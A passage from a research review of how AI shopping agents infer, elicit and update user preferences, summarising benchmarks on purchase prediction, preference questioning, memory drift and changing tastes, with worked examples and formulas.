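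The agents' searches suggest another cause. The agents tended to find useful facts about the candidates, but they found useful evidence in the person's history much less often. Most agents stopped after one round of searching.

The wording of the request affected the score more than the history did. With history available in both cases, GPT-5.2 scored 11.8 points higher with the specific query than with the vague one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people wrote the specific query after browsing and had learned what was on sale. But it suggests that one clarifying question could help more than 60 records of history.

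Yang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without asking the user, by having a language model rewrite the vague query using 20 records from the relevant category. In one session, the model changed "cloves, rosemary for haircare" to "rosemary hair growth oil", the kind of product the person bought. Methods that followed the original wording ranked raw cloves and rosemary highly. Across eight models, rewriting added an average of 1.7 points.

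### Longer histories, summaries and newer models

Giving the models more history didn't improve their scores. On a sample of 500 sessions, raising the number of records from 60 to 240 lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 24.2% to 23.8%, and Qwen3's from 22.7% to 21.9%. The kind of record also made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.6% with only product records and 24.1% with only records of the videos and livestreams the person had watched.

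Summaries had mixed effects. When GPT-5.2 extracted explicit preferences from the records, two weaker models improved by one or two points, but GPT-5.2's own score stayed at about 25%. Mem0, a widely used system that stores extracted facts about a user, raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 24.1% to 26.1% and lowered that of GPT-5.5 from 25.4% to 24.1%. Peng and colleagues also found that Mem0 did about as well as raw history.

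The newest models in the test were little better than the older ones. With vague queries, GPT-5.5 scored 25.4%, almost the same as GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 23.6%. General improvements in language models have so far done little for this task. The strongest models of late 2026 could do better, but no comparable results exist for them yet.

People also find these purchases hard to predict. On 100 of the same sessions, they ranked the purchase first 34% of the time with the vague query, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. With the specific query, the figures were 40% and 38%. People seem somewhat better at working out what a vague request means, although the difference is only nine sessions out of 100. They still failed in most sessions, which suggests that much of what decides a purchase is never recorded. For example, someone choosing between two similar face creams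 may be influenced by the smell of a friend's jar or a half-remembered advert.

### Confirming preferences and checking products

An agent that may have misread someone's taste can show the person what it has inferred before it starts shopping. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shopping Companion*, using 1.2 million products from Lazada, an online marketplace in South-East Asia. Language models wrote conversations in which a user mentioned preferences, such as a disliked brand or a shoe size, and the researchers mixed these with dozens of unrelated conversations about recipes, the weather and birthday plans.

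The agent first searched the conversations, listed the preferences it found and asked the user to confirm them. Another language model played the user. The agent then shopped for either one product or several that together qualified for a voucher and stayed within a budget. The table gives GPT-5's success rates.

| Arrangement | One product | Several products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and shopping in a single stage | 73% | 32% | 52.5% |
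| Two stages, no correction | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| User says only that something is wrong or missing | 78% | 59% | 68.5% |
| User says which preferences are wrong or missing | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
| Agent receives the right conversations | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

Corrections helped, but just separating the two stages helped more. The simulated user checked the agent's list against a complete list of correct preferences, which most real users don't have. A real shopper might approve a plausible list after a glance.

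Even with the right conversations in its prompt, GPT-5 failed on about a fifth of the tasks. Yu and colleagues examined 69 failed runs. Most often, the agent recommended a product without checking its attributes, or picked products from different shops when the voucher required a single shop. It also invented preferences, or missed the real ones because it only skimmed the past conversations. GPT-5 typically worked on the user's preferences in its first few turns and on products after that, so an early mistake misdirected the whole search.

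Training can teach a model better search habits. The researchers trained a model small enough to run on a laptop, rewarding each search according to how many of its results were relevant. Its success rate rose from 25% to 63.5%, nearly matching GPT-5's. As with UniSAR and the trained profile writer, training on the specific task helped a lot.

In the open-web test by Kim and colleagues, the products found met at most 38% of the items on a shopper's checklist. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search reached 38% when given the exact product title, although it found a product of the right brand and type in 86% of those searches. For clothing, the best system reached 28%, and when the shopper made no request, 21%.

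Much of this shortfall has little to do with taste. About a quarter of the links from ChatGPT's search failed, mostly because the pages didn't exist, and the other systems did worse. Around 70% of the price failures were products over the shopper's budget, where the agent may not have accounted for shipping, tax or a discount. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably invent fewer links. The weakness with clothing may last longer, because it is hard to describe what someone finds attractive in a written profile.

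### Simulated shoppers

A stricter test of a profile is whether a language model that reads it shops as the person does. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant. Each person did two tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. They put their choices in a basket but didn't have to pay.

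The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to build a simulated version of each participant. Each simulated shopper's profile came from a long survey on the participant's background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. The simulated shoppers did the same tasks with the same assistant.

The simulated shoppers chose the same product as their human counterparts in only one of 80 sessions (1.3%). For instance, one participant picked an LG monitor, while the simulated version picked an MSI monitor with the same resolution. The simulations also clicked on more recommendations than the people did and resembled one another more closely. Duplicates made up 45% of the simulations' selections, compared with 23% of the people's.

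Sun and colleagues point out that the simulations matched people well on whether to buy at all, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.9. That is weak evidence of similarity, because all the people chose something and the simulations did so in 76 of 80 sessions. The 1.3% also needs some caution. Amazon sells a huge number of similar monitors, and nobody asked the participants to repeat the task a week later, so it isn't clear how often people would match their own earlier choices. The profiles also contained no purchase histories. Still, the study shows that a detailed description of a person can be almost no help in predicting which product they will choose.

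### What counts as the right answer

Most of these tests score an agent by whether it picks the product that the person bought. If someone would have been equally happy with two of the 14 products they viewed, an agent that picks the one they didn't buy gets no credit. The purchase may also have depended on what the platform showed first or had in stock, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A purchase that the person came to regret still counts as correct. Peng and colleagues partly avoid this last problem, because every product they count as a right answer had earned five stars.

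The sessions that Yang and colleagues kept are also unusual because the users had looked at products or videos at least five times a day for a month and decided within half an hour. This excludes slower purchases, such as a winter coat chosen over three weeks. The researchers also selected people who had compared many similar products, which probably makes these choices harder to predict than a routine reorder of shampoo.

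The evidence comes from only three platforms: Amazon, Lazada and a video platform. Many of the profiles are also synthetic. In the Lazada test, language models invented the preferences and the researchers removed any that contradicted each other, although real people often contradict themselves. A language model also wrote the checklists that Kim and colleagues used as their standard.

### Exaggeration through repeated summarising

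An agent that keeps a taste profile for years has to keep rewriting it, and each rewrite may work from the previous summary instead of the original records. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could exaggerate a mild preference. A user says "I like mild spicy food". The first summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests chicken wings with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies.

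This example is an illustration. Lam and colleagues didn't run an experiment to see how often it happens, though they propose one that would follow an agent's memory for more than 100 turns of conversation. They suggest measuring the drift as

drift = 1 − similarity(current memory, original records)

where a language model turns both texts into lists of numbers and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. This could miss the problem in the example, since "likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" share most of their words and their topic.

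In a related finding, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories led every model tested to use its tools worse, and that a small share of biased memories could do almost as much damage as a full set. The experiments supplied the biased memories on purpose, so they show what an exaggerated profile might do, but not how readily summarising produces one.

Lam and colleagues recommend keeping the original records unchanged and correcting the summary against them at regular intervals. If every rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites could reach T × ε. With a correction every N rewrites, it stays near N × ε. If an agent rewrites a profile weekly and corrects it every four weeks, the profile will contain at most about four rewrites' worth of error after a year, instead of 52. This assumes that the corrections work well.

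The profiles in *MEMRERANK* offer a simpler safeguard, because each preference comes with a few words copied from the purchase records. The researchers removed these quotations before o4-mini made its choice and kept them only for checking. A shopping agent could show its user each preference with its quotation, and the user would notice a mismatch such as "loves very spicy food" next to an order for mild salsa.

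## Asking users what they want, and helping them find out

An agent that shows users its taste profile relies on them to spot its mistakes. It can prevent some of these by asking before it infers anything. The coat buyer could say in a few words why they returned the yellow raincoat. The agent can also ask about choices that a shop never offered, such as whether someone would still choose a plain shirt if it cost £30 more than a patterned one.

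People's own descriptions leave gaps too. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that someone who likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or just want a better serve. In the study, 388 people each had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects, such as which online articles they would read. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. It often predicted better when it had asked people questions than when they had written a description or labelled examples, and people reported that answering questions took less effort.

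### Choosing the next question

Few shoppers will answer 20 questions about a coat, so the agent has to choose carefully. A common method is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the formula

EIG(x) = H[p(y)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ)]

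where x is the question, y is the answer and θ is the taste the agent wants to learn. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the person's taste.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely explanations for the three grey jumpers: the buyer likes grey, or the buyer likes bargains and grey was on sale.

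| Question | Chance of "yes" if the buyer likes grey | Chance of "yes" if the buyer likes bargains | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $40 more for this coat in grey than in green? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Do you want a hood? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Should the coat be warm? | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Before asking about grey, the agent gives "yes" a 50% chance, so the first term is 1 bit. If it knew the buyer's taste, it could predict the answer with 90% confidence, so the second term is 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits. A "yes" raises the probability that the buyer likes grey from 50% to 90%. The agent is just as unsure how the buyer would answer a question about the hood, but that answer wouldn't help it decide between the two explanations.

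The hood question would be useful if θ also covered hoods. Information can also be useless for the purchase. If every coat in the buyer's size is black, asking about grey doesn't help the agent choose one.

In BED-LLM, a language model proposes possible answers to the underlying problem, discards those that conflict with what the person has already said, and estimates how much information each of several candidate questions would provide. This raised the success rate in the game 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask good questions. The discarding step matters because even GPT-4o often made guesses that contradicted earlier answers.

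Other systems refine how questions are chosen. *GUIDE* (2026) can choose an opening question that leads to a more informative follow-up. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which concerns surveys of groups, accounts for the chance that people will answer. This also matters for shopping agents, since a bored shopper can close the app.

An agent can also infer preferences it never asks about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this using correlations between preferences across many people. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. With five questions per simulated user, the method produced answers to medical, mathematical and other reasoning problems that matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a model that had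 learned to ask questions by trial and error. Its model of users had about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the other model. Like the pooling methods for shirts, this method probably works less well for people with unusual combinations of tastes.

Asking can also make responses worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to learn people's preferences led to responses that suited those people less well than a generic one.

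### When there is no settled preference to report

All these methods assume that the person already has an answer. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the form of the question affects which preference they construct.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a well-known experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, using chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

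Slovic explains that pricing a bet in dollars draws attention to the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the odds. Preference reversals, in which the two methods rank the bets differently, fell from 41% to 24% when many of the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. They disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that rarely apply to shopping for a coat. An agent may therefore get one ranking by asking "which coat do you prefer?" and the opposite one by asking "how much would you pay for each?"

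Users' answers may not last either. Simon (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences while they were reaching a decision faded within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. An agent that saves an answer given at that point to a permanent taste profile may be storing a preference the user no longer has.

Simonson objects in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* that much of this evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging qualities in isolation, and that people also have more stable, inherent preferences. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), argues that stable preferences are compatible with preference construction. An agent should expect both stable and constructed preferences. The coat buyer may have hated short sleeves for 20 years and still have no view on down or synthetic filling until somebody explains the difference.

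### Simulated shoppers who learn

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying, but they have to try experience goods, such as wine. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* traces this distinction to Nelson in 1970, and traces credence goods, whose quality buyers may never be able to verify, to Darby and Karni in 1973. A single coat can have qualities of all three kinds: its colour, its warmth, and whether the down came from humanely treated geese. The buyer can tell the agent about the colour before buying the coat and about the warmth after wearing it, but the buyer's feedback will never expose a false claim about the geese.

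In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) adapt these labels in a model of shoppers called CoPref. A CoPref shopper has a target product but starts out aware of only a few of the features they would care about. The shopper can form a preference about a search feature, such as price, just by being asked about it. They need to see examples for an experience feature, and they need a technical explanation for a credence feature, such as viscose or lyocell fabric. CoPref uses "credence" to mean hard to understand rather than impossible to verify.

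The researchers tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a jumper. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features, though which features varied from person to person. People could then state a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation.

CoShop, the accompanying test, has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues. Each user's target is the last item a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed so far. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target.

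| Model | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when given all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the user, so searching wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref users.

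Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents taught users too little. No model drew out more than 54% of users' preferences in any catalogue. The models asked questions and showed examples but offered almost no technical explanations, although their instructions summarised the theory behind CoPref. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the model repeated the same features.

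The lack of teaching also made it harder for users to recognise the right item when they saw it. In clothing, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time. Two of the models scored lower in all three catalogues when given the users' histories. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete catalogue entries raised its average accuracy from 36% to 46%.

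That improvement probably overstates how much long descriptions would help real people. A simulated user can form a preference as soon as the agent mentions a feature in the right way, and never forgets it. A real shopper would stop reading well before the end of a list of 77 clothing features. The test may also understate how well plain questions work. The researchers sorted features by comparing each person's past choices with the catalogue, which made a book's author a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, though most real readers can say whether they like an author without a technical explanation.

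*AcCoRD* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different set-up. Some of its simulated shoppers form a preference only when the agent mentions a particular feature, such as the carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on these preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on requirements that the shopper already had but hadn't mentioned. The 100 shopping scenarios contained only about 35 preferences that formed this way, so the exact scores on them are uncertain. Prompting the models to consider what they didn't know about the shopper did not consistently improve results.

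Training may work better than prompting. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewarded small language models for helping simulated users work out what they wanted. The trained models learned to offer several contrasting options when a user was vague, then to refine one once the user had reacted. They generally uncovered more of what users wanted than a model trained to favour clarifying questions, because users often couldn't answer those questions. In a writing study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, against 80% for the original model, which is a difference of one person if the three groups were equal in size.

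### Steering a recommender in plain language

A curation agent can let people react to what it shows and adjust their request as they go. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, added this ability to an ordinary recommender:

score = usual score + w × v(u, i, r)

The usual score depends mainly on predicted engagement. The value v estimates how well item i would satisfy user u given a written request r, such as "never recommend me war movies", and the weight w sets how much the request counts.

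Using a language model to score every film for every request would be far too slow, so the researchers had it score 220,000 examples in advance, then trained two other models to reproduce its scores. One model turns the user's request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each film. The dot product of the two lists gives v, much as in matrix factorisation. The system can compute the films' lists beforehand, so a new request requires only one new list.

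Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the recommender twice for eight minutes each, once with only genre and decade filters and once with written requests as well. On a seven-point scale, adding requests raised their rating for how easily they could express their preferences from 3.2 to 6.2, and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

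Letterboxd users are keen on films and used to describing them, so other people might find less to write. The benefit also depends on the weight w, which the platform would normally set. A platform could offer a text box but set w so low that what users wrote barely changed their recommendations.

### When the user is learning too

Most recommenders treat an accepted suggestion as evidence of taste, but people also accept things to find out whether they like them. Wang and Putrevu's *Personalizing Recommendations for a Learning User* describes an algorithm, BAIR, that accounts for this.

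Suppose a shopper expects a new yoghurt to be between 2 and 9 out of 10, and their usual one to be between 5 and 7. They accept the new one because it might be better. After several pots, they narrow their estimate to between 2 and 4. That is below the lowest score they expect from their usual yoghurt, so they refuse the new one from then on. The system records only the acceptances and refusals. An early "yes" means only that the shopper hasn't ruled the yoghurt out.

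BAIR begins by offering all the options and dropping any that the shopper refuses, which gives the shopper time to learn. It then keeps offering whichever remaining option has the fewest acceptances, until only one is left. In simulations, it beat three algorithms that didn't account for users learning. But the number of offers it needs can grow in inverse proportion to the chance of settling on the wrong option, so cutting that chance from 10% to 1% could take ten times as many offers. That is feasible for yoghurt, which people buy often, but not for winter coats, which they buy rarely.

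### Chance discoveries and planted preferences

Webster (2026), in *The Pink Skirt Problem*, describes shopping online for a blue blazer and buying a pink skirt instead. Webster argues that the wish for the skirt didn't exist until the skirt appeared on screen, and that an agent told to find a blazer would have returned only blazers. This is a single anecdote, but the low scores for newly formed preferences in *AcCoRD* suggest that the problem is real.

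An agent doesn't have to follow a request so narrowly. It could use one recommendation in five for something outside the request, and let the user change that share. Written requests can also widen a search. In the Letterboxd study, they cut the proportion of recommended films that people had already seen from 15% to 5%, and one participant saw value in "deliberately underspecifying" a request. Discovery in shops and magazines was never entirely left to chance either. Webster compares the skirt to an advert that a reader notices on the way to an article, but an advertiser paid to put it there.

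However, designed exploration has limits. Agents' low scores in the AgenticShop test suggest that they are still poor at guessing, unprompted, what people would like. The shopper also has to be looking at the options, so an agent that buys the blazer and reports back afterwards has no chance to show them a skirt.

An agent that helps someone form a preference can also influence what they end up preferring. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that an assistant has more of this influence when people start with no direction. Suppose the coat buyer has never thought about filling, and the agent praises down and shows three down coats. The buyer may then sincerely ask for down, but might have asked for synthetic filling if the agent had begun by explaining how well each filling copes with rain. CoShop can't detect this, because the researchers fix each user's target in advance and anything the user learns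 about their own taste points towards that target. An agent could explain both fillings before recommending either, then ask again a few days later which the buyer prefers, when a preference that came only from the conversation may have faded.

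## Telling lasting taste from passing circumstances

Asking someone the same question again a few days later is a small case of a method from personality psychology. Psychologists measure the same people on several occasions and write each measurement as

measurement = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's stable level, the state is the effect of the occasion on that person, and the error is noise. For a shopper, the trait might be a general liking for plain clothes, the state might be a beach holiday next week, and the error might be an accidental tap. A liking can be stable even if the person would rather not have it.

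The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Var means variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. Suppose an agent rates the boldness of every garment people buy, and the variance is 1 for trait, 2 for state and 1 for error. The ICC is 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25%, so a single purchase is weak evidence of the buyer's general taste.

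Averaging over more purchases helps little unless the occasions differ. With ten purchases on ten unrelated occasions, the variance from state and error falls to a tenth, and the trait accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.3) = 77% of the variation in people's averages. If all ten purchases were for the same holiday, only the error shrinks, and the trait accounts for 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.1) = 32%, compared with 25% for a single purchase.

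### How much people vary between occasions

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated the ICC, the share of variance due to stable differences between people, from three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people, written in different forums. Software extracted psychological features from each post in two ways. GPT-4o then filled in standard questionnaires as if it were the post's author, covering 26 traits such as neuroticism, need for security and willingness to gamble. Stable differences between people accounted for 26% to 28% of the variance, and the other 72% to 74% was within persons.

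The larger share combines passing state and measurement error. Separating the two would have required several posts by the same person in the same forum. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, confirms that the estimate doesn't remove measurement noise.

The smaller share is doubtful too. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates it, because people's averages differ partly by chance. Suppose every score were random, with a variance of 3. Averages of three scores would still have a variance of 1, and an uncorrected calculation would give an ICC of 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% even though nobody had a stable trait. The estimates for the 26 traits lie between 25% and 31%. A floor at 25% would make them consistent, although Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced less consistent figures.

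Some of the variation seems real. For example, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on need for security. Harry and Feng also cite decades of other personality research in which people vary more from moment to moment than they differ from one another. The general finding is therefore better supported than the exact percentages.

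Even an accurate figure for Reddit might not apply to shopping. The posts date from 2006 to 2016, and the researchers deliberately chose people who wrote in several forums. Someone can sound desperate in one forum and confident in another while their taste in clothes stays the same. Grocery orders probably vary less between occasions than the tone of posts does, and presents may vary more.

Harry and Feng distinguish responses to a situation that nearly everyone shares from those specific to one person. An agent can learn shared responses, such as buying warmer clothes in November, from other people's data. It can learn that someone switches to loud shirts on holiday only by observing that person on several holidays.

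### Giving old choices less weight

The simplest way to let a preference model follow a changing taste is to reduce the weight of each choice as it ages:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

Suppose a shopper bought ten plain shirts a year ago and three baby gifts last week.

| Half-life | Total weight of the shirts | Total weight of the gifts | Gifts' share of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no decay) | 10 | 3 | 23% |
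| 365 days | 5.0 | 2.96 | 37% |
| 30 days | 0.002 | 2.55 | Over 99% |

With a half-life of 30 days, the agent will treat the shopper as interested in almost nothing but baby items. A half-life of 365 days keeps the shirts in the majority, but a taste the shopper had really dropped would take a year to lose half its influence. No half-life can identify the three items as presents, because the formula uses only dates.

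In shopping, decay can also understate a lasting taste, because a gap in purchases doesn't have to mean a loss of interest. Someone who owns ten good shirts may buy no more for two years and like them as much as ever. The right half-life also depends on the attribute. The weight given to an adult's shoe size should hardly decay at all, whereas an interest in cots might last six months.

### Separate models for now and for the long run

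A recommender doesn't have to settle on a single half-life. It can keep a long-term model, fitted to years of choices, and a short-term model, fitted to the last few searches and clicks, and combine them:

score = (1 − g) × long-term score + g × short-term score

where g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the current session counts. Suppose a baby toy scores 0.1 in the long-term model and 0.9 in the short-term one, and a plain shirt scores 0.8 and 0.1. While the shopper is looking for a present, g might be 0.7, which puts the toy ahead by 0.66 to 0.31. If g falls to 0.1 the next day, the shirt leads by 0.73 to 0.18.

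Keeping separate short-term and long-term models prevents one afternoon of gift shopping from taking over the recommendations, but somebody still has to decide what should pass from the first to the second. If every purchase passes, the gifts end up in the long-term model too.

Labelling purchases by context addresses the problem more directly. If the agent knows that the toys were presents for a niece, it can ignore them when choosing the shopper's clothes and use them when the niece's birthday comes round. But labels divide an already small record. Thirteen purchases spread over five occasions average fewer than three per occasion, so the agent has to rely more on the shopper's purchases for other occasions or on data from other people.

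Language models may also make poor use of labels for a user's state. Harry and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two smaller models questions along with descriptions of the user's psychological state. Adding any description changed the models' answers, but the answers hardly differed between an anxious user and a driven one. Newer models may do better.

### Keeping, revising and overwriting in an agent's memory

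An agent with a written memory has to decide what to do when a new statement conflicts with an old one. It can store both, rewrite the old one, or merge them into a summary.

*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems that make this choice differently. Language models generated 15 months of activity for ten simulated users, with about 1,772 events per user across 16 apps for purposes such as shopping, fitness and messaging. The users' possessions, habits and preferences changed with the seasons and with life events. They never stated their preferences outright, so the agent had to infer them from scattered actions. Every three simulated months, GPT-5-mini used what each memory system retrieved to fill in a description of the user's current state, and a language model graded the description.

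| Memory system | What it does with new information | Fall in preference score, month 3 to month 15 | Score on newly changed preferences, month 6 | Same, month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | Stores it as a separate record | 11.3 points | 85% | 59% |
| HippoRAG2 | Adds it as separate linked facts | 15.9 points | 88% | 63% |
| SimpleMem | Merges it with related memories | 23.6 points | 89% | 47% |
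| A-Mem | Revises existing notes | 26.5 points | 89% | 39% |

The fifth system, MemoryOS, summarises records in batches, and its preference score fell by 25.2 points. The systems that kept old and new information apart held up best, probably because merging the two blurs the difference between what a person used to like and what they like now.

Habits lasted better than preferences. In three of the five systems, the scores for habits barely changed, since every repetition adds similar evidence. A preference that appears only once is easy to lose. One simulated user mentioned liking technical white papers and webinars in a single email. SimpleMem retrieved that email in the first three checks, but by the fourth, accumulating records about workshops and cooking had displaced it. At the end, the agent described the user as preferring hands-on learning.

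Xie and colleagues attribute over 93% of failures to the evidence the memory supplied. They sampled 300 failures for each system and task, and had GPT-5.4 check whether the evidence cited with each answer was enough to answer correctly. The evidence was complete and unambiguous in only 2% to 7% of cases. This result depends on one language model's labels, and it may blame the memory for some failures where the answering model received the necessary records but didn't cite them.

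Systems can also fail to recognise an occasion. The systems tested scored between 52% and 57% when asked directly about a user's habits, but between 5% and 10% when they had to write a suitable reminder from a scene alone, such as a Sunday at 9:15 with coffee just poured. The memory contained the user's 9:30 budget review, but the scene didn't mention budgets, so the model had to work out which habit was relevant. An agent that has labelled a purchase "for the niece's birthday" could fail in the same way if the next request doesn't mention the niece.

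### Noticing that a preference has changed

Better retrieval won't be enough if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from what it retrieves. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the change in her preference. The model has to choose which of five replies would suit her now. When a preference has changed, one of the five replies usually matches the old preference.

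The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than random guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

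These averages alone are weak evidence that models have particular difficulty with changed preferences. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the errors have some other cause. A smaller experiment provides stronger evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, respectively, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models could apply a change when the user stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the conversations.

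A standard keyword search didn't help either. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random draw of the same size. A conversation about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a question about how to phrase advice.

People can usually make these inferences. A majority of a three-person panel picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. But an agent shouldn't assume that every big event changes someone's taste. To make their simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 events were followed by large shifts in at least two of the six ratings, and some of those shifts may have been noise. In the benchmark, by contrast, 59% of the questions concern changed preferences. When a user mentions a new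 job or a move, it is safer for the agent to ask whether an old preference still holds, since one sentence from the user made such a difference.

### Memory in complete tasks

*VitaBench 2.0* tests how well agents act on users' preferences. Its agents order deliveries, choose shops and restaurants, and book travel for 56 simulated users, who together have more than 2,000 preferences. These preferences appear, disappear or change from one task to the next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50% of the tasks when it could read the full history, 45% when it maintained its own memory, and 43% when it retrieved old records by similarity.

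A memory often helped weaker models. Across 27 models and settings, a memory that the agent maintained itself raised 14 scores and lowered 13, including the six highest. This is probably because a summary spares a weak model from reading a long history, while a strong model can read the history and loses whatever the summary leaves out.

Even when the researchers gave the agents the user's true preferences, Claude models completed only 51% of tasks and DeepSeek models 53%. Agents often picked popular or highly rated items instead of ones that suited the user. They did particularly badly when a preference depended on circumstances they had to ask about or look up. Claude models averaged 27% on those tasks, against 46% on the others.

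### Recording changes, scoring stability and waiting for more evidence

One remedy is to store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory that records the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date it takes effect. If someone switches from quick solo workouts to long outings after joining a hiking group, an agent planning their weekend can retrieve the whole record, instead of two conflicting statements and no way to choose between them. In multiple-choice tests on simulated users, the method beat the next best memory system by 1.8 to 4.8 points.

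The method relies on a language model to detect the change, which was the step that failed in HorizonBench. In a similar test there, Li and colleagues told the two newest models to take notes on the relevant conversations, recording any changed preferences, and then answer from the notes. Accuracy was 21.5% and 42.0%, lower than when the models read the conversations directly. Transition records should help most when the user states a change or shows it repeatedly.

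Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, score how stable each preference is instead. Their system, ChronoProfiler, combines how often a preference has appeared, how long the period is between its first and last appearance, and how recently it appeared:

- frequency = 1 − exp(−count / a)
- duration = 1 − exp(−(last date − first date) / b)
- recency = exp(−(today − last date) / c)

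The constants a, b and c set how quickly each score rises or falls. Three gifts bought in one week would score high on recency but near zero on duration, so they wouldn't dominate the profile as they do with a 30-day half-life. Regular purchases for someone else, such as the fortnightly nappies, would still score high on all three.

The test used photos and videos that seven real people had collected over several years, with their own notes on what each one meant. Adding the stability scores improved descriptions of the person by 0.3 to 2.7 points, depending on the language model, but made recommendations about 2.4 points worse with all three models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scores emphasise recurring preferences over details specific to an occasion. With seven people and small differences, neither effect is certain, but the explanation is plausible. For example, someone's most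 stable preference in clothes may be for plain shirts, but they may want something quite different for a carnival.

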